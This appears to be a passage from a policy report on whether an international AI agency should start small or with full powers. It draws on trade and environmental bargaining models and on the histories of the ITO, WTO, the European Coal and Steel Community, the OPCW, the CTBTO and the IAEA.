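If members decide by simple majority, the order in which states join does not affect the final outcome, because the three least keen states eventually outvote the others. Starting small helps only if the rules make it hard for later members to undo what the first members agreed.

The advantage of gradual admission also depends on the five founders moving in small steps. If a keen state could instead make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the state at 4 would prefer an offer just short of 8 to no agreement, and the offer would pass with four votes out of five. A well-managed founding bargain could therefore immediately achieve almost as much as gradual admission.

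Another disadvantage of starting small is that it takes time. Depth times the number of members gives a crude measure of total cooperation. The two keenest states produce 18 a year, while all five at a depth of 6 would produce 30. If one state joins every five years, the growing group's cumulative total takes 23 years to catch up with that of a body founded by all five at 6, but only seven and a half years if that body stays at 4. The depth all five would accept at the founding therefore matters a lot to anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years.

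The reluctant states would also need a reason to join. The state at 2 is much closer to 0 than to 8, so it would stay out unless membership brought other benefits or its preferences changed. Gilligan points out that a state can refuse to sign a treaty, whereas a district that loses a vote in a national legislature must obey the law.

Narrow agreements may at least last longer. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses a different model, in which a coalition can start small and grow large. It finds a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

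### If members can take on different duties

Gilligan mainly objects to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If two states want to clean up a shared sea and a third does not, the two can let the third keep polluting more than they do without polluting more themselves. All three can be better off if the reluctant state cuts its pollution a little and the others cut theirs a lot.

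In Gilligan's model, each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and would like everyone else's to be zero. If state *i* pollutes at level *xᵢ* and would prefer *zᵢ*, its utility is

*Uᵢ* = −(*xᵢ* − *zᵢ*)² − Σ *xⱼ*²,

where the sum runs over all the other states. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, the states go without a treaty for that round and another proposal follows. Members that cheat face a period in which the others go back to polluting as they please.

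Gilligan considers a case in which four states each want to emit 1 unit and a fifth wants to emit 2. Without a treaty, they emit 6 units in total.

| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the heaviest polluter |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other three | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Heaviest polluter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

In this case, including the reluctant state makes the agreement deeper as well as broader, because three of the other states cut more now that they get something in return.

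The result assumes that the treaty cannot take effect without the heaviest polluter. That state would rather stay out and benefit from the others' cuts while making none, but it signs because refusing would leave everyone without a treaty for the time being. Gilligan admits this is a limitation, since real treaties usually enter into force without every relevant state. A country with leading AI companies could therefore decline to join, and the others might go ahead anyway.

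Historical evidence supports both sides. The GATT started with 23 members, about 60 percent of the world's market economies at the time, and Gilligan finds no sign that its core members kept anyone out for being too protectionist. India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world, was an early member. The euro, by contrast, requires a single money supply, and governments discussed letting a "hard core" of countries go first and set strict conditions for joining.

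*Depth* can also mean several things at once, so Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider a simple choice between depth and membership misleading. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups have trouble agreeing on deep cooperation in their first trade agreement. They expect this problem to disappear in follow-up agreements.

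For AI, whether to start with every country or only the keenest depends largely on the duty. Countries that host the most advanced developers could accept inspectors while the rest only reported accidents, and Gilligan's reasoning would then favour inviting everyone. A ban on some especially dangerous kind of training would need nearly identical rules for all members, because developers could move the training to a country with a looser limit. That would strengthen the case for starting with the keenest, but a ban among them alone would leave other countries free to do the training.

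### How growth fails

Members can block an institution from gaining new powers. The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, decides by consensus, so any member can stop its work. It finished negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1996, though India blocked the text's formal adoption there. Despite expert staff and new crises, the consensus rule then kept the forum from producing another treaty for more than 25 years.

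A weak body can also become an excuse for inaction, because governments can point to it when someone asks what they are doing. In 1947 the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that it had no power to act on complaints of abuses, although people were sending them in large numbers. It kept to this position until 1967, when its parent council authorised it to examine serious violations, after many newly independent states had joined the UN and pressed for action on apartheid. Without the commission, governments might have built something stronger sooner, or nothing at all. The case at least shows that a small body may have to wait for its membership to change before it can grow.

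Drift is harder to notice because nobody has to vote for it. The Universal Postal Union's rules let postal services in poorer countries pay low rates to have small packages delivered abroad. The rates attracted little public attention until online shopping grew and Chinese sellers could post goods to American customers for less than some American sellers paid. Members agreed on a major reform in 2019, after the United States threatened to leave.

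A small AI body might not have a member with both the motive and the influence to force such a correction. Suppose its mandate covered only publicly released models, and companies then began keeping their most capable systems for internal use. The body could keep its budget and legal powers and publish its reports on time while examining a shrinking share of the risk.

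## What became of institutions designed with full powers at the start?

Governments have tried several times to settle an institution's powers before it opened. The International Trade Organization (ITO) and the nuclear authority that the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946 never opened. The European Coal and Steel Community and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) started with binding powers and used many of them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) built a worldwide monitoring network under a treaty that has never entered into force. A few well-known cases can't show how often such attempts succeed, but they help explain why some fail.

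### The trade organization that never opened

American and British officials planned the ITO during the Second World War as part of a wider economic settlement. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, describes how the talks grew from two governments to 18 in London in 1946, 23 in Geneva in 1947 and 56 in Havana, where negotiators finished the charter in March 1948. The Havana Charter gave the ITO a very broad mandate, covering tariffs, import quotas, employment, economic development, foreign investment, cartels and commodity prices. The ITO was also strong on paper, because members could take disputes to the International Court of Justice for binding rulings.

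The negotiators had to allow many exceptions to get agreement on so much. Most of the countries at Havana considered themselves underdeveloped and wanted to protect new industries with import quotas. An earlier draft had required them to ask the ITO first, but the final text required the ITO to approve such quotas automatically in a range of cases. American companies had asked for stronger protection of their foreign investments, but the resulting clauses arguably weakened it.

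Fifty-three countries signed the conference's final act, but the exceptions reduced support for the charter in the United States. Protectionists feared a "superstate" that would override American sovereignty. The National Association of Manufacturers favoured freer trade, and even some kind of trade organization, but thought this one would do more harm than good. When governments add issues to a package, they may win over reluctant countries but create new opponents in their own legislatures.

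Clair Wilcox, one of the American negotiators, privately told advisers that the charter would mostly stop other countries from doing things the United States did not want to do itself. This argument might have persuaded Congress, but the administration could hardly make it in public, because the other governments also had to ratify the charter and needed to believe they had got a good deal.

President Truman (1949) asked Congress in April 1949 to authorise US membership of the International Trade Organization. By then, the main supporters of the organization's charter had left the State Department, and the Korean War soon took up Congress's time. The administration gave up in December 1950, and Britain dropped the charter two months later. Most other governments had been waiting to see what the United States would do, and the United Nations treaty record, *Havana Charter for an International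 Trade Organization*, lists no acceptances. *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, commented that without the United States the organization "could have no real meaning".

The GATT survived because it did not need this vote. A 1934 law, which Congress had repeatedly renewed, let President Truman cut tariffs through trade agreements without returning to Congress for approval. The 23 governments at Geneva had agreed on tariff cuts while drafting the ITO's charter, and they took the GATT's trade rules largely from that draft. In January 1948 they began applying the agreement provisionally, until the ITO could take over. The GATT's small staff came from the commission preparing for the ITO.

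The GATT was a by-product of negotiations for a more ambitious body, the International Trade Organization (ITO), although people often cite it as proof that institutions can start small. Without those negotiations, governments would have had no such text to apply. Some might also have been less willing to accept weak arrangements if they had known these would last 47 years.

It is unclear how much was lost when the ITO failed. Toye thinks it might have attracted more poor countries than the GATT, which gave them little reason to join because it spent the 1950s cutting tariffs on industrial goods. But Toye also thinks the ITO might have done no more for the world economy than the GATT did.

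### How the WTO lost its judges of appeal

Under the GATT, a government that lost a dispute could stop the members from adopting the ruling. The WTO's founders reversed this rule. A ruling by a panel of experts now becomes binding unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges for each case.

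However, the founders left one veto in place. Members appoint these judges by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The first Trump administration blocked new appointments until too few judges remained to hear a case. The WTO has not guaranteed binding two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). A government that loses can now appeal to a body with no judges, which stops the ruling from becoming binding. The United States did this itself in February 2026, after a panel ruled on some of its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

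The United States argues that the judges exceeded their authority by creating rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint has lasted through more than one presidency. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, notes that the Biden administration kept the block in place and wanted to reconsider appeals as part of a broader reform.

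The most recent attempt to end the block came on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that members start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. The rest of the system still partly works. At the same meeting, Brazil requested a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent, and China and Türkiye asked for more time to settle a dispute over electric vehicles, on which a panel had reported in July. Some members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, and members have discussed making panel rulings final.

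The WTO therefore lost one of its strongest powers without any change to its treaty. An AI agency could fail in the same way if its inspectors had full legal powers but appointing the chief inspector required every member's consent.

### Coal, steel and a tax of its own

The European Coal and Steel Community took much less time to create. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed it in May 1950. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in April 1951, and all six parliaments ratified it. The High Authority began work in August 1952, 27 months after Schuman's proposal.

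The High Authority could issue binding decisions to coal and steel companies, fine them, and block mergers and cartels. It could also tax them up to 1 percent of the value of their production, or more with the governments' approval. It began collecting 0.3 percent in January 1953 and raised the rate to 0.9 percent within the year. This income made it a credible borrower, and in 1954 the United States lent it $100 million.

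The six governments agreed so quickly partly because each had something to gain. France wanted access to German coal and some assurance that German heavy industry would not supply another war. West Germany wanted an end to Allied controls on that industry. Britain disliked the idea of a supranational authority and stayed out, so the others did not have to weaken the treaty to satisfy it.

But the High Authority could not use all its powers on its own. If demand collapsed, it needed the approval of the council of national ministers to declare a "manifest crisis" and impose production quotas. It asked for this approval in 1959, when unsold coal piled up, and the ministers refused. In 1980, the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work, asked again during a slump in steel. This time the ministers agreed, and the quotas lasted until 1988.

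This power had gone unused for 28 years before it became important. It would have been hard to add during a steel crisis, when each government was trying to protect its own mills. This is a good argument for writing powers into a treaty before anyone expects to use them.

In May 1952 the same six governments signed another treaty, for a European Defence Community with a common army and much the same supranational approach as the coal and steel community. In August 1954, two years after the coal and steel community opened, the French National Assembly refused to take up the treaty, and the plan collapsed. France had proposed the army when the Korean War made a Soviet attack seem more likely, but that fear had eased by 1954. Many deputies also found a shared army much harder to accept than shared rules for steel.

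### Inspectors for chemical weapons

The OPCW was strong when it opened, but it took far longer to create. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 and finished the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 1992. During those 12 years, Iraq used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks. Several governments also prepared by holding trial inspections at chemical plants, which taught negotiators how inspectors could work without exposing trade secrets.

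The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries and entered into force on 29 April 1997. A preparatory commission had spent four years in The Hague writing procedures and training inspectors. The inspectors started visiting sites in June and completed more than a hundred inspections by the end of the year. In 1998, its first full year, the OPCW, which implements the convention, had a budget of about 140 million guilders (€64 million) and around 500 staff, roughly 200 of them inspectors.

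The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to any member state, both for routine visits and to investigate alleged violations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Its strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which one member can demand at any site in another. The suspected member cannot refuse, and the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

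No member requested a challenge inspection in the OPCW's first 25 years. A government that demands one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the accused country may retaliate with a demand of its own. The threat may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. Through routine inspections, the OPCW had verified by July 2023 the destruction of all the chemical weapons that its members had declared, some 72,000 tonnes, 16 years after the original deadline.

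Syria was a harder test. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some weapons and used them again. At first, the OPCW's investigators could establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the investigators also identify who was responsible. They did this without amending the treaty. Russia opposed the decision but could not block it, because a two-thirds majority was enough. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

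The OPCW could punish the Syrian government but could not force it to reveal what it had hidden. Uncovering it became much easier after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The following month, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

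The OPCW may not have the money to finish this work. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause its work in Syria. The full €83 million is only about 30 percent more than the 1998 budget, and prices have risen much more since then.

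### A test ban network without a treaty in force

The Conference on Disarmament also negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. After India blocked its adoption there, the UN General Assembly adopted it by a vote in September 1996 (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026).

A vote could not bypass the treaty's rule on entry into force. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Thirty-five have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial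 pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that Tonga had ratified, but Tonga is not one of the 44.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had a much easier rule. Ratification by any 65 countries was enough to bring it into force, and about 130 signed it at the opening ceremony in January 1993. The table shows how much this matters if each country decides independently, as in the simplified amendment example.

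| Chance that each state ratifies | Chance of getting any 65 of 130 | Chance of getting all 44 named states |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Almost certain | 10% |
| 80% | Almost certain | 0.005% |
| 60% | 99% | Less than one in a billion |

The negotiators nevertheless had a reason to name particular states, because a test ban without the countries most likely to test would achieve little. The easier rule was also risky, because the OPCW could have opened without either of the two largest owners of chemical weapons. The US Senate approved the convention only five days before it entered into force, and Russia ratified it six months afterwards. But once the date of entry into force was set, both countries risked having others run the OPCW without them.

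The CTBTO has nevertheless built most of its monitoring system. The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, which was supposed to get everything ready and then hand over to the permanent organization. It is still running the system 30 years later. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives this count for the end of 2025:

| Status of monitoring stations | Number |
|---|---|
| Certified | 293 |
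| Installed but not yet certified | 8 |
| Under construction | 2 |
| Contract under negotiation | 5 |
| Not started | 13 |
| Total planned | 321 |

The full plan also includes 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive particles and gases, and 14 of them are certified for particles. The commission had 325 staff at the end of 2025. Its 2026 budget is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, or about $149 million at the exchange rate of mid-2025.

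The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). Five hundred tonnes is about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

It cannot, however, send inspectors to a suspicious site, because on-site inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026). In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, where one team played the inspectors and others the country under suspicion (Floyd, interviewed in Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, 2026).

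The network could grow without a treaty in force because it mostly needs willing hosts. A country that hosts a seismic station loses little and gets data that can also help with tsunami warnings. Inspectors, however, are most needed in the countries that most oppose them. The unratified treaty was still useful to the builders because it listed the stations and their locations. An AI agency might similarly be able to build up its tests and records before a treaty lets its inspectors enter data centres without permission.

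Money has been a recurring problem here too. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States temporarily lost its vote that year because it owed $38 million, and that the organization warned it could not complete the network without the money. Signatories paid about 95 percent of the dollar part of their 2024 dues by the end of that year, but only 84 percent of their 2025 dues. By 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's dues in full, but the United States had not, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026).

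The CTBTO has delayed replacing major parts of its ageing network by making them last longer, but acknowledges that it cannot do this indefinitely. Members have frozen the 2026 budget at its 2025 level. An article from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that the United States should attach clear goals to any further support. It objects that Washington pays for its own stations while subsidising those of other countries. This shows how weak the duty to pay can become when a large contributor has never ratified the treaty.

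### Why some of the bargains held

| Institution | Powers in the founding text | Money | What followed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITO | Broad trade rules and binding court rulings | No secure income | It never opened, and the GATT did part of its work | The United States gave up less than three years after the charter |
| European Coal and Steel Community | Binding decisions over two industries | A levy on producers | It used most of its powers, one of them only in 1980 | 27 months from proposal to opening |
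| OPCW | Inspections in any member state | Members' dues | It verified the destruction of all declared stocks and gained a new power in 2018 | 17 years from first working group to opening |
| CTBTO | Global monitoring, with inspections after entry into force | Signatories' dues | It built most of its network but cannot inspect | 30 years since signature, and still waiting |

Narrow scope seems to help, but it does not explain every outcome. The Havana Charter covered so much that almost every American interest group could find something to dislike, while the coal and steel treaty affected only two industries. The test ban treaty is narrower than either, prohibiting a single kind of act, yet it still has not entered into force.

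Agreement about the problem probably mattered more. By 1992 the largest owners of chemical weapons had already decided to destroy most of their stocks, so the OPCW mainly had to check that they did. But the governments at Havana disagreed about whether poor countries should open their markets at all, and the charter's exceptions hid this disagreement without settling it. Some of the chemical disarmament that followed would have happened anyway, so the OPCW deserves only part of the credit for it.

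Governments agree much less about AI. Some worry most about losing control of advanced systems, and others about falling behind or being denied access to the technology. If founders tried to satisfy all of them in a single treaty, they could end up with something like the Havana Charter.

Ratification in the United States was decisive for three of the four institutions. Congress never voted on the ITO. The Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 but rejected the test ban treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999. The chemical weapons treaty had the support of the American chemical industry. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, so American companies stood to lose sales if the Senate rejected it. No industry had a comparable reason to support the test ban, and its opponents doubted that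 the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them. Many other things also changed between the two votes, including relations between President Clinton and the Senate.

AI companies would have a similar influence over an agency that inspected them. Some might lobby for a treaty that let them sell more freely to member countries or replaced many sets of national tests with one. A treaty that offered them only inspections would have fewer supporters in the legislatures that matter most.

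Only the coal and steel community had an income that did not depend on governments paying each year. The OPCW and the CTBTO both rely on dues, so a single large member can leave either short, and taking away that member's vote does not replace the money. Governments could in principle fund an AI agency with a levy on data centre spending instead. If companies spent $400 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $400 million, considerably more than the OPCW and CTBTO budgets combined.

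Collecting the levy would be the hard part. The High Authority billed companies directly, and if a company refused to pay, national authorities had to enforce the High Authority's decision. The countries with the largest AI companies would have to grant an AI agency the same right. If their governments collected the levy and passed it on, they could withhold it as easily as they now withhold dues.

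## Was the International Atomic Energy Agency born strong?

People who want an international AI institution founded with full powers can cite the IAEA, and so can those who want one to grow from small beginnings. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, gave inspectors very wide access, but the first inspection took place five years after the agency opened, and most countries' duty to accept inspections comes from a later treaty. The IAEA was also created after an attempt to set up a much stronger body had failed.

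### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the US State Department. They thought inspectors alone could not control atomic energy if countries ran dangerous plants themselves, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own the world's supplies of uranium and similar materials and carry out all the dangerous work. It would spread its plants among countries so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

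President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, the authority would own or manage only the activities that threatened world security, and would license or inspect the rest. Violators would be punished swiftly, and no country could veto the punishment. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

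Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote effectively ended the plan, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

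Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any sequence of steps would have favoured one side. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what Americans did not know about its research and its uranium, and that the plan asked it to reveal both first. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans could also have shown them what to bomb. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials felt little urgency because they expected their monopoly to last for years, but it ended in August 1949.

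Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which mattered less than it seemed. The columnist Walter Lippmann and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation would collapse and a UN vote would make little difference. An AI agency could face the same problem with its most powerful members, even if its voting rules were perfect.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons for other powerful technologies. Fear of a new technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy, but the support may be shallow. Baruch's team, for example, wanted an agreement only if it required no substantial compromises from the United States. Technical experts can shape proposals, but secrecy and domestic politics can distort what governments do with them. A country that negotiates also risks revealing its weaknesses and getting nothing in return.

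This is only one case, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. It is also a poor test of whether starting strong works, because Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory and would probably have rejected a much weaker inspection agency too.

### A smaller bargain

In November 1945, according to Fischer (2007), the American, British and Canadian leaders publicly proposed safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. When President Eisenhower returned to the idea of international control in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, the emphasis had shifted from safeguards to sharing nuclear material. He proposed that countries with nuclear material donate some of it to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity.

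Eisenhower openly proposed to start small. In his speech, reprinted in Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, he conceded that the first donations would be small, but argued that governments could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that a worldwide inspection system would cause.

The negotiators nevertheless wrote strong inspection powers into the Statute, which 81 countries approved in October 1956. Article XII lets the IAEA examine the design of reactors, demand operating records and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". If a country breaks the rules, the agency's Board of Governors reports it to the Security Council.

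However, the strong powers in Article XII apply only when the IAEA itself provides help or material, or when the countries concerned ask for safeguards. A government could therefore join the agency, sit on its board and never admit an inspector.

They also chose a sensible rule for when the Statute would take effect. It needed 18 ratifications, including those of at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. If each of these five had an independent 80 percent chance of ratifying, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least three would ratify, but only a 33 percent chance that all five would. The rule ensured that some major nuclear countries would take part, but no single one could block the agency. By contrast, any of the 44 countries named in the test ban treaty can stop that treaty from taking effect. The Statute took effect in July 1957, nine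 months after it opened for signature.

### Inspectors with nothing to inspect

David Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked for the IAEA for more than two decades, later wrote that in its first years the agency had ["no safeguards and nothing to safeguard"]. Its regular budget for 1958 was about $3.5 million, or roughly $37 million in 2023 prices. In June 1958, India proposed that the agency should not set up a safeguards division for the time being, and the Soviet Union agreed. The board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. The following month, the agency appointed the division's first member, the Canadian physicist Roger Smith.

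The agency also lacked customers. Fischer explains that uranium was plentiful, so few countries would have needed nuclear material from the agency even if it had kept a store. The United States preferred to supply friendly countries directly and check on them itself.

In 1958 the United States went further and agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear organization of the six European Community countries, inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, the American who ran the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower. The American member of the board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished", according to Fischer. But the United States cared more about tying West Germany to its neighbours. The decision kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. It also gave the Soviet Union little reason to support IAEA inspections, since they excluded West Germany,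 the country it distrusted most.

Japan gave the agency its first safeguards work in 1959, on a research reactor that used Canadian uranium. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. In *Inspectors for peace*, Roehrlich describes the IAEA of this period as mainly a scientific and technical organization.

### From single reactors to whole countries

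The board had spent several days arguing over the rules for the Japanese reactor, and its members did not want to repeat this for every shipment. In January 1961 it therefore approved general rules for reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, mostly research reactors. The agency could now apply a standard system in any country that asked for it.

The detailed rules for inspectors, approved that June, were much more cautious than Article XII, which gave inspectors access "at all times". Many board members were uneasy about letting foreigners into advanced laboratories, so the agency normally had to give at least a week's notice. Governments could also reject any inspector and decide which route the inspectors took.

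The next expansion began when the Soviet Union changed its mind in June 1963. Fischer thinks the main reason was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear industry, though the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret over helping China's bomb programme also contributed. The board soon extended the rules to reactors of any size and adopted a simpler system in 1965. In 1966 it added plants that reprocess used fuel, and in 1968 it added plants that make new fuel.

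The IAEA's inspection work grew because the United States began to insist that countries buying American nuclear technology accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. Almost all of them objected at first, but they depended on American supplies. Between mid-1964 and mid-1970, the number of reactors covered by safeguards agreements rose from 36 to 78. Safeguards were still a small part of the agency's work. In 1965 they cost $354,000, less than 5 percent of its budget.

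These agreements covered particular reactors or shipments, so a country could still build a bomb with other equipment. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and both superpowers feared that others would follow. They responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in effect a second founding bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, they got a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers undertook to negotiate on disarmament. Those five did not have to accept inspections themselves.

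The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, and a committee open to all IAEA members then spent eight months drafting a model safeguards agreement. The agreement gave inspectors the right to make their own measurements instead of relying on a government's accounts, and to request special inspections if the government's information was inadequate. But the industrial countries won a concession that limited inspectors on routine visits to agreed "strategic points" within a plant.

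Japan and Euratom's non-nuclear members refused to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until they knew what inspections they would face. Their safeguards agreements came into force only in 1977, 20 years after the IAEA opened.

### What Iraq had hidden

The inspection system was good at checking what a country declared but bad at finding what it left out. Iraq had signed the treaty, and IAEA inspectors had found nothing wrong at the sites it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had also been working on three methods of enriching uranium for a bomb, using undeclared material and buildings.

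The inspectors now had exceptional powers in Iraq, because the Security Council had imposed those powers on a defeated country. By September 1994 they had made 634 visits to 151 sites and supervised the destruction of more than 1,900 pieces of equipment. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA, argued that to find hidden programmes elsewhere, the agency would need information about where to look, a clear right to go there and support from the Security Council.

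In 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. The model agreement had allowed them since 1971, but the agency had never used the power in this way. Like the coal and steel community's power to impose production quotas, this power went unused for about two decades before it was needed.

North Korea soon tested the agency. Laboratory analysis suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and American satellite images showed two probable waste stores that it had not declared. When Blix demanded to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council merely invited it to comply. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the known programme but postponed the inspection for at least five years. The inspection never took place, and North Korea tested a bomb in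 2006.

The IAEA could make some improvements under its existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites to look for traces of secret work. Other improvements required governments' consent, so in May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol for countries to sign. A country that adopts the protocol must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and equipment exports. Inspectors can also visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice.

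Iraq's deception led to much stronger inspections, but mostly in countries willing to accept them, because the protocol remains voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria had not done so when Trevor Findlay wrote the IAEA chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024).

### A Statute that hardly changes

None of these expansions required an amendment to the Statute. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote at the General Conference, which is the annual meeting of all members, and then ratification by two thirds of all members. Three amendments have taken effect, all about seats on the board. The first took a little over a year, the second under three years and the third more than five.

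In 1999 the members approved a fourth amendment, which would enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43. In 2023 the agency had 178 members, so the amendment needed 119 ratifications, but well under half of the members had ratified it. Before it can take effect, the board and the General Conference must also each approve, by 90 percent of those voting, a list assigning every member to a region. Israel's neighbours have resisted including Israel in their region.

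IAEA members have failed to complete an amendment on Board seating in 27 years, so they would probably have had little chance of adding compulsory inspections by amendment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem because the Statute already allowed the IAEA to apply safeguards when states asked. Governments could make safeguards compulsory in a separate treaty and give the work to the existing agency.

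### Money, staff and access

The figures below come from Fischer and, for the last row, from Microsoft. The conversions to 2023 prices use American consumer prices and are approximate.

| Year | Regular budget | In 2023 prices | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $5.2 million | $55 million | 424 |
| 1970 | $12.3 million | $96 million | 1,081 |
| 1980 | $78.9 million | $292 million | 1,597 |
| 1990 | $173.7 million | $405 million | 2,175 |
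| 1995 | $251.2 million | $502 million | 2,295 |
| 2022–23 | $419.8 million | $420 million | About 2,560 |

The agency's budget roughly tripled in real terms in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a much larger job. Exchange rates distort the comparison, since the agency spends most of its money in Austria, and much of the budget pays for other work, such as nuclear safety. Even so, it is clear enough that governments paid for a large agency after they had agreed what it should do.

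Only about 200 of the agency's staff are on-site inspectors. The United States pays up to a quarter of the regular budget, which has grown little in real terms since the mid-1980s, apart from an increase for safeguards in 2003.

Lack of access limits the IAEA more seriously than lack of money. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009. Iran accepted unusually extensive inspections under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites nine days after that. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. By November, inspectors had been unable for five months to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, last estimated at about 440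 kilograms.

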